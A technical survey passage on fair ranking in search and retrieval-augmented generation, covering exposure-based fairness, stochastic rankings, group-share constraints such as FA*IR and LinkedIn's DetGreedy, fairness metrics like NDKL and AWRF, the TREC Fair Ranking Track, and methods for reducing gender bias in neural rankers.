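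Each list must have a single fixed order, so the system has to solve an integer program, which is much harder than a linear one. Biega and colleagues therefore rerank only 100 candidates at a time, made up of the most relevant ones and those whose exposure falls furthest short of their fair share. This shortcut fails when none of the sources with large shortfalls is relevant enough for a top place. The system then falls back on the relevance order, and unfairness starts growing again.

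They tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance and repeating one ranking 20,000 times. In one set of tests, they assumed that only the top result gets any attention. Unfairness grew steadily when they sorted by rating. When they allowed any order, unfairness returned almost to zero once per cycle, after each listing had had a turn at the top. With Geneva's 1,728 listings, a cycle takes 1,728 searches, which may be a long wait for a host who needs bookings soon.

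The method's effect also depends on how relevance is distributed among the candidates. On simulated data where every candidate was equally relevant, reordering did not reduce ranking quality. When relevance fell exponentially with rank and only the top result got attention, any threshold of 0.5 or above blocked every change. The method can therefore improve fairness most when candidates are similarly relevant, which is also when sorting them by relevance is hardest to justify.

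Small sources are harder to compensate because they appear in few rankings. Biega and colleagues ran about 20,000 queries on data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated each person who wrote answers as a source. Each person appeared in few of the rankings, so the system needed longer to even out their exposure. An operator can shorten the wait by tracking exposure for a whole website or brand instead of for each page. Larger organisations would then get more exposure, because their relevance adds up over many pages. Biega and colleagues leave the fairness of that outcome as a policy question.

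Balancing exposure across different queries also creates a problem for readers. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) object that a system may make up for a source's missed exposure on the wrong query. A medical site that got too little exposure on questions about asthma could be ranked higher on a question about health insurance, where its page is less useful.

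### Equal exposure for equal relevance

Diaz and colleagues instead judge each query separately, over repeated draws from a stochastic ranking. Their principle is that passages with the same relevance grade should have the same expected exposure. An ideal system would put all the passages with the highest grade at the top in random order, then shuffle those with the next grade below them, and so on. The exposure that passage i would get from this ideal system is its target, tᵢ. If eᵢ is its actual expected exposure, the system's error is

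Σ (eᵢ − tᵢ)² = Σ eᵢ² − 2 Σ eᵢtᵢ + Σ tᵢ²

The term Σ eᵢ² measures disparity and rises as exposure concentrates on a few passages. The term 2 Σ eᵢtᵢ measures relevance and rises as more exposure goes to relevant passages. The last sum is fixed for a given query.

For example, if three passages are equally relevant and attention halves at each rank, a fixed order gives them exposures of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, while the ideal shuffle gives each 0.583 on average. The relevance term is 2.04 in both cases. Disparity is 1.31 for the fixed order and 1.02 for the shuffle, so the errors are 0.29 and 0. Ordinary nDCG would give both systems a perfect score.

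Target exposure depends heavily on how finely assessors grade relevance. If they mark all six passages in the running example as "relevant", each has a target exposure of 0.551. If every difference of 0.01 counts as a separate grade, the target is the sorted list, and B again gets 45% less exposure than A. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that the principle leaves a group underexposed if its passages tend to get lower grades, and they suggest using a different target in such cases.

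To produce varied orderings from existing relevance scores, they use Plackett-Luce sampling. The system draws the passage for rank 1 at random, with probability

yᵢ^α / Σⱼ yⱼ^α

where yᵢ is the score of passage i. It then removes that passage, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws the passage for rank 2. The exponent α controls the randomness and works as an inverse temperature: a low α corresponds to a high temperature, meaning more random orderings. At α = 0 all orderings are equally likely, and at very high values the system nearly always returns the sorted list.

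The right α depends on how far apart the scores are, so a value that suits one reranker may be useless for another. For the six passages, α = 1 makes the order almost uniformly random, with A1 first in 17% of draws and B3 in 16%. At α = 100, A1 comes first in 72% of draws.

Plackett-Luce sampling is much simpler than the linear program and needs no group labels, but it doesn't guarantee any particular share. Diaz and colleagues compared it with randomly swapping positions, using search runs from TREC and two film recommenders. Plackett-Luce kept more relevance at every level of disparity, as expected of a method that uses the scores.

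They also trained a ranking model directly for expected exposure and scored it by the area under the curve of relevance against disparity, where a larger area is better. Training for equal exposure within relevance grades raised the area from 0.229 to 0.238. Training for parity between groups of web pages, defined by PageRank, raised it from 0.112 to 0.178. Training probably helped more with parity because random sampling can even out exposure between similar passages but has no information about groups.

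Expected exposure has since become a common measure. The *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes an evaluation in which systems returned several rankings for each query and organisers measured the expected exposure of author groups. By 2022, the track's task for editors collected 100 rankings per query. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (2026) examines the three best runs from that task, which all used multi-armed bandits, methods that learn by trial and error which options work best. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) applies Plackett-Luce sampling with α to RAG.

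The mathematics has changed little. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) still describes a ranking system by a doubly stochastic table, and *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) still compares actual exposure with target exposure but allows other distance measures.

### Equal shares, shares by merit, or neither

Defining fairness as equal exposure or as exposure in proportion to merit makes little difference for the six passages. Equal exposure gives each group 0.551, while proportional exposure gives them 0.561 and 0.540. The choice matters when groups differ greatly in measured relevance, and the right definition then depends on why they differ.

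If the scores are accurate, there is a good case for proportional exposure. Biega and colleagues base it on equity, the idea that people's rewards should match what they contribute. Parity can require a system to promote passages that almost nobody finds useful, as in the example where DCG fell by 21%. That is a large loss for readers, and it is especially hard to justify if the less relevant group has no history of disadvantage.

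Proportional exposure requires relevance scores with the right ratios, but these scores were made for sorting, which requires only the right order. Subtracting 0.70 from every score in the example leaves the order unchanged but lowers the group means to 0.09 and 0.06, so group A should now get 1.5 times group B's exposure instead of 1.04 times. Many rerankers produce scores with no natural zero, so a "fair" share can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

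*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* calls this requirement comparability and tests whether relevance scores inferred from simulated clicks meet it and four other requirements. In all three datasets, the inferred scores were stable, settled with more training and on average rose with true relevance. But they failed on comparability for individual items, where their rank correlation with true relevance was between 0.09 and 0.27, below the chosen minimum of 0.3. The ratios between group averages were close to correct, which suggests that click data may support proportional shares for groups even when it is too noisy for single passages.

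The scores also failed a test of availability, which requires unbiased scores for every item. This result is less convincing because the test compared discrete relevance grades with continuous predictions, and their distributions would differ anyway. The concern is still reasonable, because position bias means a system learns little about passages it has always ranked low.

If the relevance scores reflect past bias, a proportional rule passes that bias on to the exposure. Suppose both groups have a true relevance of 0.80, but past bias leads the system to score B at 0.40. The rule then assigns A twice as much exposure as B. The sorted list gives A only 1.82 times as much, so under the rule, that list would be too generous to B.

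Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention when an operator suspects bias but can't confidently correct for it, or when a list doesn't answer a query, such as a list of candidates in an election. Equal attention gives the right shares in the example with halved scores, because the groups are actually equally relevant. When the gap in scores reflects both a real difference in relevance and prejudice, neither rule gives the right shares.

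The shares can instead be set without using the relevance scores. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* notes that laws or knowledge of the field can supply them, and cites the Rooney Rule, which requires American football teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. An operator can write such shares into the linear program as a target distribution. Someone still has to defend the target, but at least the judgement is explicit. Zehlike and colleagues write that fairness "is never purely technical", because it always rests on some set of values.

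Another objection is that exposure may not be what sources need. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), which studies platforms that match users with each other, argues that fair exposure alone doesn't keep people active, and calls fairness "at best, a heuristic proxy" for retaining them. Retention is a business goal, so this doesn't show that fair exposure is wrong. But publishers could make a similar objection, since exposure is of little use to them if it brings no readers or income.

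### Fair on average, uneven for each reader

All these methods can satisfy their constraints even when every individual list is lopsided. *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recruiting site that tosses a coin to decide which of two groups to show, then lists that group's ten best candidates. The lists average five candidates from each group, but every recruiter sees ten from one group and none from the other.

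The same can happen with the six passages. If half the readers get all of A followed by all of B, and the rest get the reverse, the two groups get exactly equal exposure. DCG is 2.567, only 0.1% below the best possible result under parity. But someone who reads only three passages sees only one group, and neither number reflects this. If the system ties the random choice to the user's identity, repeating the search gives that reader the same order again.

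When a lottery decides the order of passages, researchers call fairness before the draw *ex ante* and fairness of the list actually shown *ex post*. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) defends ex ante fairness as fairness of procedure. A lottery gives two equally good passages the same chance of coming first. That is a good justification to give a source that lost the draw, but a poor one to give readers, who had no stake in the lottery and may see only one list.

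Random ordering needs many draws to share exposure evenly, even between sources. If a coin toss decides which of two groups comes first for each query, there is a one in eight chance that the same group comes first for four queries in a row. Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, therefore consider this approach most useful for queries that many people repeat. For rare queries, amortised fairness, which tracks each source's exposure across queries and makes up shortfalls later, is more promising, despite the risk of boosting a source on a query it doesn't suit.

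Some of the unevenness can be avoided without changing expected exposure or DCG, because different mixtures of orderings can produce the same table of probabilities. The parity table above is an equal mixture of A-B-A-B-A-B and B-A-B-A-B-A, but also of A-B-B-A-B-A and B-A-A-B-A-B. Both mixtures have a DCG of 2.570. In each list of the first mixture, the group that starts second gets 25% less exposure than the other, while in the second mixture it gets only 15% less.

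A designer can also require every list to meet limits on how many places each group gets. In *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023) note that lists drawn from a stochastic ranking typically miss such limits by about √k places in the top k, or about three places in a top ten. Their algorithm draws only lists that meet the limits, while keeping each item's guaranteed chance of appearing in a given part of the list. In their tests, its utility was at most 6% lower than that of existing methods. When two groups each get one place in every successive pair of ranks, they prove that the algorithm achieves at least 81% of the best fair solution's utility under the usual DCG weights.

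### When rank doesn't determine attention

Every calculation so far assumes that a passage's exposure depends only on its rank and, in some cases, on the relevance of the results above it. Heuss and colleagues consider lists where this assumption fails. Earlier research had found that an item that looks very different from its neighbours, such as a paper with thousands of citations among papers with a handful, draws extra attention. This makes the exposure of the other items uncertain, so a system that shows such lists may not meet its fairness constraints.

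FELIX tries to avoid lists with outliers without changing any item's expected share of exposure. It solves the usual linear program and splits the resulting table into orderings. It keeps the orderings without outliers, recombines the rest into a new table and splits that table again. This can reduce the number of lists with outliers because an item that stands out in one list may look ordinary in another. After a set number of rounds, FELIX accepts any lists with outliers that remain, because dropping them would change the expected shares.

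Heuss and colleagues also extended the linear program to systems that show only the top k of n candidates. The table has n rows and k columns, and a row may add up to less than 1 because some passages don't appear. Their version of the decomposition takes time at most proportional to k³n², compared with n⁴√n for the full table. For k = 10 and n = 100, these expressions equal 10 million and 1 billion.

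The test of FELIX used academic search data from TREC's 2020 fair ranking track, with 112 test queries. A paper counted as an outlier if its citation count was far from the average of the top ten. Fairness error below is the squared distance between actual exposure and exposure proportional to relevance.

| Method | nDCG at rank 10 | Fairness error | Chance that a list has an outlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
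| Sorted by predicted relevance | 0.370 | 7.22 | 41% |
| Random order | 0.249 | 6.29 | 47% |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.275 | 6.24 | 47% |
| FELIX, one round | 0.279 | 6.23 | 39% |
| FELIX, 20 rounds | 0.279 | 6.22 | 20% |

Twenty rounds of FELIX halved the chance of an outlier compared with one round, with no loss of relevance or fairness. Compared with sorting by the learned ranker, FELIX lost about three quarters of the ranker's relevance gain over random order, yet its fairness error was barely lower than that of random order. The proportional exposure constraint on individual papers caused this loss of relevance, since one round of FELIX is just the linear program and its decomposition.

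FELIX needs many possible orderings to choose from. In simulations, it removed more outliers as the number of candidates grew. A constraint on only two groups leaves most cells of the table empty, so there is little to recombine. FELIX also needs to identify the lists whose exposure is uncertain. Citation counts made those lists easy to identify here, but Heuss and colleagues say that other effects, such as clickbait, need separate tests.

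## How do rerankers control each group's share of the top results?

A lottery can share exposure fairly over a thousand queries and still give one reader ten passages from the same group. To balance every list, an operator can instead control how many places each group gets. The reranker then needs a target distribution, a rule for how far a list may depart from it, and a group label for each passage, which operators often lack. A list can pass one well-known rule and fail another, as the six-passage list sorted by relevance does.

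### A minimum for every rank

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) sets a minimum number of items from a "protected" group for every prefix of the list: the first item, the first two, the first three and so on. The method was designed for ranking job candidates but works the same way for passages. It checks every prefix because readers stop at different ranks.

The minimums come from a binomial test. Suppose the target share is 0.5 and someone fills each place by tossing a coin to decide which group it goes to. Even this fair process sometimes gives the protected group few places. FA\*IR rejects a prefix only if the coin would produce so few protected items, or fewer, with a probability of at most α. With α = 0.1, the first three places can all go to the other group, because that happens in 12.5% of cases. Four in a row happens in only 6.25%, so the first four places must include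 a protected item. The same calculation gives the rest:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If B is the protected group, the sorted list A1-A2-A3-B1-B2-B3 passes the test at every rank, even though B gets 45% less exposure than A. The test detects only shortages too large to be explained by chance, and six places provide little evidence, so it is a weak safeguard for short lists. A generator that receives three passages could get none from B.

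The test runs at every rank, so the chance of wrongly rejecting a fair list grows with the list's length. When a fair coin decides each position, 13% of ten-item lists miss at least one of the ten minimums. Zehlike and colleagues therefore lower the threshold for each test until a fair list has a 10% chance of being rejected overall. For a target of 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.0313 in a list of 40 and 0.0096 in a list of 1,000. This correction also lowers the minimums. At 0.0313, the top ten needs only two protected items instead of three.

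FA\*IR sorts each group by relevance. At each rank, it takes the best remaining protected item if the minimum requires one, and otherwise the best remaining item from either group. Zehlike and colleagues prove that, among lists that meet the minimums and keep each group in relevance order, this list does the least harm to the worst-affected item, where harm is the gap in score between an item and a weaker one placed higher.

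"FA\*IR: A Fair Top-k Ranking Algorithm" tests its method on about 18,000 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict reoffending, and lists the 1,000 people with the lowest predicted risk. African Americans made up 51% of the data but only 25% of the list sorted by score. With a target of 50%, FA\*IR raised their share to 46%, roughly the lowest share that its corrected significance test accepts in a list of that length. The worst-affected person dropped 319 places, but nDCG fell only to 0.986 because it summarizes the whole list and can hide a large loss to one individual.

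An alternative method adjusts the protected group's scores to match the distribution of the other group's scores. It reached 51% with an nDCG of 0.978 and a drop of 393 places. On US college admission test scores, however, it had the smaller drop, 241 places against 365.

### Keeping pace with a target

In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) of LinkedIn use a stricter rule without a statistical allowance. If a group's target share is p, its count in the first k places should be p × k, rounded down or up. With two groups and equal targets, the first two places must include one item from each group, and the first four must include two. The sorted six-passage list breaks this rule at ranks 2, 3 and 4. Geyik and colleagues also consider their rule easier to explain than a significance test.

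Their simplest algorithm, DetGreedy, fills one place at a time:

1. If any group is below its minimum for this rank, take the highest-scoring next item among those groups.
2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring next item from any group that is still below its maximum.

For the six passages, A1 takes first place. Group B is then below its minimum for rank 2, so B1 comes next. Repeating this check gives the ranking A1-B1-A2-B2-A3-B3. DCG falls from 2.581 to 2.577, a loss of 0.2%. But group A always comes first because its scores are slightly higher, so group B still gets 25% less exposure on every query. To equalize exposure over time, the operator would also have to vary which group starts.

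DetGreedy always meets the minimums for up to three groups. With four or more it can fail, because several groups may need the same place. Two variants look ahead to avoid this. Suppose three groups have targets of 55%, 30% and 15%, and have five, three and one of the first nine places. No group is below its minimum at rank 10, so DetGreedy takes the higher-scoring item from the first and third groups, the two below their maximums. The variants choose the first group, because it will need another place by rank 11, while the third won't need one until rank 14. A fourth algorithm can rearrange earlier choices, and Geyik and colleagues prove that it always meets the minimums. In simulations, DetGreedy kept the highest nDCG of the four.

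LinkedIn tried DetGreedy in its search tool for recruiters, with gender as the attribute. For each search, the target was the gender distribution among all candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. For three weeks in 2018, a random half of the tool's users got the reranked results:

| Measure | Sorted by score | DetGreedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches in which every gender met its minimum at every rank | 33% | 95% |
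| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | – | within 1%, not significant |
| Messages accepted by candidates | – | within 1%, not significant |

Skew is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a group's share of the list and its target share, and MinSkew is the skew of the worst-off group. The change from −0.259 to −0.011 means this group went from about 77% of its target share to 99%.

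The first two rows mainly confirm that the algorithm worked as designed, since they measure what it enforces. The message counts are better evidence of whether reranking made the tool less useful, because they depend on what recruiters and candidates did. Reranking caused no detectable loss, and LinkedIn extended it to all users of the tool. However, the counts combine all candidates, so they don't show whether candidates of the under-represented gender heard from more recruiters.

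### Two measures, two verdicts

A pass or fail doesn't show how far a list is from its target. One measure that does is normalised discounted cumulative Kullback-Leibler divergence (NDKL), which Geyik and colleagues adapted from earlier work:

NDKL = (1/Z) × Σᵢ wᵢ × KLᵢ

Here wᵢ is the usual rank weight and Z is the sum of the weights. KLᵢ compares the group shares in the first i places with the target by adding up share × ln(share / target) for each group. It is zero if the shares match exactly. For the sorted six-passage list and a target of half each:

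| Rank | Share so far, A / B | KL | Weight | KL × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% / 0% | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 100% / 0% | 0.693 | 0.631 | 0.437 |
| 3 | 100% / 0% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.347 |
| 4 | 75% / 25% | 0.131 | 0.431 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 60% / 40% | 0.020 | 0.387 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.356 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.541, and dividing by 3.305 gives an NDKL of 0.466. Lower scores are fairer, but no order of these passages can score below 0.21, because the first passage always belongs to a single group.

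Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) makes one comparison over the whole list, between the groups' shares of total exposure and their target shares. The score is 1 minus the divergence between the two distributions, so higher is fairer. The usual divergence is Jensen-Shannon, which averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. In the sorted list, group A has 64% of the exposure and group B has 36%, which gives an AWRF of 0.984 with base-2 logarithms.

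The two measures can rank the same lists differently:

| Order | NDKL | AWRF | LinkedIn rule | FA\*IR, uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-A-A-B-B-B | 0.466 | 0.984 | Fails at ranks 2–4 | Passes |
| A-B-A-B-A-B | 0.221 | 0.996 | Passes | Passes |
| A-B-B-B-A-A | 0.238 | 0.999 | Fails at rank 4 | Passes |

The alternating list is the fairest of the three by NDKL, but A-B-B-B-A-A is the fairest by AWRF because it gives the two groups the most nearly equal exposure possible in a fixed order. In AWRF, B's three middle places offset A's first place, whereas NDKL counts the imbalance in the first four places. If a system passes only the first few passages to the generator, a measure of prefixes is more informative than a total that includes passages the generator never receives.

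AWRF also has several versions. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) report in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* that AWRF's originators considered a statistical test for the comparison, while Raj and Ekstrand proposed distances such as Kullback-Leibler divergence. Using Kullback-Leibler divergence with the same base-2 logarithms would lower the sorted list's score from 0.984 to 0.939. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

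Schumacher and colleagues checked eleven measures of group fairness against thirteen desirable properties and found that most measures have only a few of them. For example, a score should show which group is at a disadvantage. NDKL and AWRF don't do this, because with equal targets they give B-B-B-A-A-A the same score as A-A-A-B-B-B. Scores should also have fixed limits, which the ratio of two groups' exposures does not have. The measures did worst when a system ranks a whole population, such as every applicant for a job. Most had the properties required for ranking a small selection from a large collection, which is the usual situation in RAG.

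### Where the target comes from

All these rules and measures take the target as given, and changing it can reverse the verdict. Suppose a top ten has three passages from region B. B supplies 20% of the relevant passages in the candidate pool but has 60% of the world's population. Four defensible targets give these results:

| Basis of the target | Target for B | Skew | FA\*IR minimum in the top ten |
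| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant passages in the pool | 20% | +0.41 | 0 |
| Average of pool and population | 40% | −0.29 | 2 |
| Equal shares | 50% | −0.51 | 3 |
| World population | 60% | −0.69 | 4 |

The list over-represents B by the first standard and under-represents it by the other three. The list meets the uncorrected FA\*IR minimum at rank ten for every target except the last.

LinkedIn based its targets on the qualified candidates. Geyik and colleagues connect this choice with equal opportunity, meaning that a qualified candidate's chance of reaching the top results doesn't depend on their group. Using all candidates, qualified or not, would give demographic parity instead. In RAG, a target based on the pool never requires passages that the retriever didn't find, but it carries over the retriever's mistakes. If the retriever misses half of group B's relevant passages, B's target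 falls too, and a list that matches the lower target will still look fair.

Equal shares avoid this problem but depend on how the designer defines the groups. Splitting B into two groups, one per country, raises B's total target from half to two thirds. Population shares make sense for a question about how people celebrate weddings, but they would reserve most of the places for passages from other continents if the question were about Norwegian fjords.

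Zehlike and colleagues expect the target for FA\*IR to come from a law or a formal commitment. They cite a Spanish rule that at least 40% of political candidates in larger districts must be women, but few laws apply to passages.

The organisers of the TREC Fair Ranking Track, a shared evaluation that used Wikipedia articles in 2021 and 2022, compromised between matching Wikipedia's current coverage and giving groups equal exposure. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) argue in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* that the first target would reward systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases, while the second would ignore real differences in relevance. Nobody has good data on what the distribution would be without those biases, so the organisers averaged the distribution among relevant articles with that of the world population for location, or with equal shares for gender. This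 is reasonable when both considerations matter, but weighting them equally is a convention.

### The TREC Fair Ranking Track

The TREC Fair Ranking Track began in 2019 with academic abstracts. Teams reranked the abstracts without knowing which author groups the organisers would use to score the rankings (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020, *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track*). This favoured methods that worked for many definitions of a group.

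*Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a task involving WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve Wikipedia articles on a topic. Given keywords for a project, a system had to find articles for the project's editors to work on. Fairness mattered because articles that editors never see are less likely to improve. One part of the task required a single ranked list for the project's coordinator, and the other required 100 lists per query because different editors could see different lists.

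In 2021, the groups combined the continent an article was about with the gender of its subject. The 2022 track added the subject's era and occupation, along with the article's age, its popularity, the location of its sources, the first letter of its title, and the number of other languages it appeared in. First letters mattered because editors often work through lists alphabetically. Treating every combination of attributes as a separate group gave more than 11 million groups.

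For single lists, the score was AWRF × nDCG, so a system had to do well on both. The table compares each year's winner with a run whose name identifies it as relevance-only:

| Year | Run | nDCG | AWRF | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Winner | 0.207 | 0.830 | 0.176 |
| 2021 | Relevance only | 0.212 | 0.656 | 0.137 |
| 2022 | Winner | 0.724 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
| 2022 | Relevance only | 0.604 | 0.525 | 0.325 |

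The 2021 winner had 27% higher AWRF than the relevance-only run and only 2% lower nDCG. The confidence intervals for the two runs' combined scores overlap, but such a large gain in fairness with so little loss of relevance is encouraging. Fairness methods that year included diversifying results by location and by an inferred demographic attribute, and giving each group places in proportion to its total relevance.

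In 2022, the winner led on relevance instead, and no run had a higher AWRF than the relevance-only run. One team reranked keyword results towards the target in three ways: by greedy diversification, by giving more attention to protected groups, and by enforcing fairness at each position. Its runs had an AWRF of only 0.448 to 0.491, probably because there were so many groups. A list of 500 articles can match a target over continents and genders fairly well, but it can cover only a tiny fraction of 11 million combinations.

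Fairness methods did better when systems returned many lists. The best run, a multi-armed bandit, had an expected exposure loss of 1.12, against 2.22 for a relevance-only run. The bandit's advantage came from the disparity term, which was 1.08 against 2.24. It did worse on the relevance term, which is higher when exposure matches the target, at 0.049 against 0.079. A system can improve this score far more by spreading exposure widely than by directing it to the right groups.

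### Language-model rerankers

Modern rerankers are much better at judging relevance, but this doesn't seem to change group shares. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) tested six of them on the 2022 track's data, including three that write out their reasoning before judging a passage. Each reranked 500 articles per query. Across all settings, nDCG at rank ten ranged from 0.247 to 1.000, while AWRF stayed between 0.33 and 0.35. In statistical tests, every reranker's AWRF was equivalent to that of its input list.

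This evidence is weaker than it looks. The tests treated differences below 0.05 as equivalent, and the whole observed range was 0.02. AWRF also couldn't vary much, because ten articles can't cover many combinations of eight attributes. Scores on single attributes were much higher and varied more. When most of the pool was relevant, Rank1, a reasoning reranker, had an AWRF × nDCG of 0.35 for all attributes together, but 0.94 for gender and 0.83 for the location of the article's subject. nDCG was close to 1, so these figures are close to AWRF alone.

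Individual lists can still change a lot. For a query about types of sailboat, seven of the top ten keyword search results were articles about American boats. Rank1 returned a more varied list that included boats from Indonesia, Palau and Portugal, without being instructed to diversify.

A next step is to add such an instruction, or examples of balanced lists, to the prompt. Samuel and colleagues kept their prompts neutral and left steering towards fairer results to future work. A reranker that scores each passage separately can't balance the list this way, because it has no information about how many passages from the same group as the passage it is scoring are already in the list. A reranker that orders many passages in one prompt could follow the instruction, but only if it can tell which group each passage belongs to, and Samuel and colleagues point out that documents often don't mention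 attributes such as geography. If the operator has labels to put in the prompt, DetGreedy can use the same labels and, for up to three groups, guarantee the minimums whenever the pool has enough passages. Prompting therefore seems most useful for groups that are hard to label in advance, such as viewpoints on an unfamiliar question.

Randomness alone doesn't balance groups either. *Towards FairRAG* found unequal exposure by gender in every trial, with both standard ranking and a stochastic ranker designed to equalise exposure among relevant documents. The paper proposes a ranker that also accounts for group representation.

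*Fair RAG* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines control of group shares with a correction to the generator. Its Fair Greedy Reranker builds a list whose prefixes stay close to a target mix of groups. A second component measures the remaining imbalance with a signed version of NDKL, which also shows which group the list favours. A third component uses this measurement to adjust the generator's logits, the raw scores for possible answers before conversion to probabilities. The adjustments are small and mostly affect close decisions, and the generator needs no retraining.

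Haque and colleagues tested this on predicting people's occupations. Their method had the lowest NDKL of those compared, with both dense and keyword-style retrievers. It also had the lowest Risk Difference, the gap between groups in how often the system makes a given favourable prediction, and largely preserved task performance. Because the method changes both the passages and the logits, its lower Risk Difference can't be attributed to fairer passages alone. A predicted occupation is also easier to correct than an open-ended answer, where no single set of logits represents the decision. Unlike reranking alone, the correction requires access to the generator's logits, which an operator who rents a model may not have.

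## How can reranking steer away from stereotyped or harmful passages?

A list can give every group its target share even if most of its passages are demeaning. To prevent that, a reranker needs a score for each passage's content, which it can combine with relevance before sorting. Researchers have based this score on counts of gendered words, a language model's judgement of harm, and distance from an avoid set. Each method can misclassify a harmless passage as harmful, or the reverse.

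### Counting gendered words

Much of this research concerns gender and uses MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with questions from Bing's search logs. In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) looked for questions that mention no gender but return passages mostly about one gender. They took the questions with the most skewed results and asked crowd workers to identify those that referred to a gender. Removing these left 1,765 neutral questions, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect".

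A list's bias was its average score for male words minus its average score for female words. Every ranker showed a male bias, and in 92 of 96 comparisons the bias was larger for neural rankers than for BM25, a standard keyword method. Over the top ten passages, the bias was 0.076 for BM25 and 0.096 for a ranker built on BERT-Base, an early language model.

In this measure, opposite biases cancel out, so five all-male passages and five all-female ones can give a score of zero. Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, therefore score the neutrality of each passage separately:

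neutrality = 1 − |female share − ½| − |male share − ½|

The shares are fractions of the passage's gendered words, which come from lists of 158 words per gender, including first names. A passage with six female words and four male ones scores 0.8, while one with words for only one gender scores 0. A passage with at most one gendered word counts as fully neutral. NFaiRR, the score for a whole list, adds up the passages' neutrality scores, weighted by rank as in DCG, and divides by the highest total that the candidate pool allows.

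They tested rankers on 215 of the neutral questions for which two researchers agreed that skewed results would be socially problematic, such as "how important is a governor?" BM25 had an NFaiRR of 0.786 and the small ranker BERT-Mini had 0.854, so this time the neural ranker did better. The questions, word lists and standard of fairness had all changed. The first measure accepts an even mix of male and female passages, while NFaiRR requires each passage to be neutral.

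A random ordering of the top 200 keyword results would score 0.948 on average, higher than any ranker tested. Part of this gap is probably due to how the questions were selected, since all 215 come from a set that Rekabsaz and Schedl chose because its top results were skewed. The gap could also mean that sorting by relevance promotes gendered passages.

A more basic problem is that word counts measure mentions of gender, not stereotypes. "A man should lead and a woman should follow" has one male word and one female word, so its neutrality score is 1. "She was the first woman to govern the state" has two female words and no male words, so its score is 0. A reranker that relied on this score would demote the second sentence but not the first.

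### Training a ranker to avoid gendered passages

Neutrality can be used during training. Rekabsaz and colleagues trained a ranker called AdvBert alongside a second network that predicts, from the ranker's internal representation, whether a passage is gendered. Training adjusts the ranker so that it still predicts relevance but the second network fails. With BERT-Mini, the fairest version raised NFaiRR from 0.854 to 0.931 but lowered nDCG from 0.252 to 0.197. A milder version reached an NFaiRR of 0.900 with an nDCG of 0.258, so about 60% of the fairness gain was possible without any measured loss of relevance.

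Another approach adds a penalty to the ranker's training loss. Rankers often learn from pairs made up of a relevant and an irrelevant passage for the same question. SeyedSalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, in *Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases*, use the loss

max(0, margin − score of relevant passage + score of irrelevant passage + bias of irrelevant passage)

The loss reaches zero only when the relevant passage outscores the irrelevant one by at least the margin plus the irrelevant passage's bias, so the ranker learns to push gendered irrelevant passages further down. The researchers did not penalise relevant passages because MS MARCO has only 1.06 of them marked per question on average, and penalising the only relevant example could stop the ranker from learning to recognise relevance.

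On the 215 questions, their version of BERT-Mini reduced a bias measure based on gendered language by 9%. Its mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, fell from 0.203 to 0.188. AdvBert reduced the same bias measure by 28% but lowered MRR by 20–25%. The penalty raised the MRR of the even smaller BERT-Tiny from 0.173 to 0.190.

Some reported reductions look larger than they are. On one measure, BERT-Mini's bias fell by 94%, but only from 0.008 to roughly zero. On the full set of 1,765 questions, its bias on the same measure started at 0.051 and fell by only 3%.

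Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri, in *A Regularization Framework for Gender Bias Mitigation in Dense Neural Rankers*, later tested the penalty on relevant passages as well. These are the changes for BERT-Mini over the top ten results:

| Passages penalised | MRR, 215 questions | NFaiRR, 215 questions | MRR, 1,765 questions | NFaiRR, 1,765 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant | −3.5% | +1.8% | −7.7% | +0.9% |
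| Relevant | +10.7% | +8.2% | +1.1% | +8.8% |
| Both | +8.8% | +12.0% | −3.7% | +15.0% |

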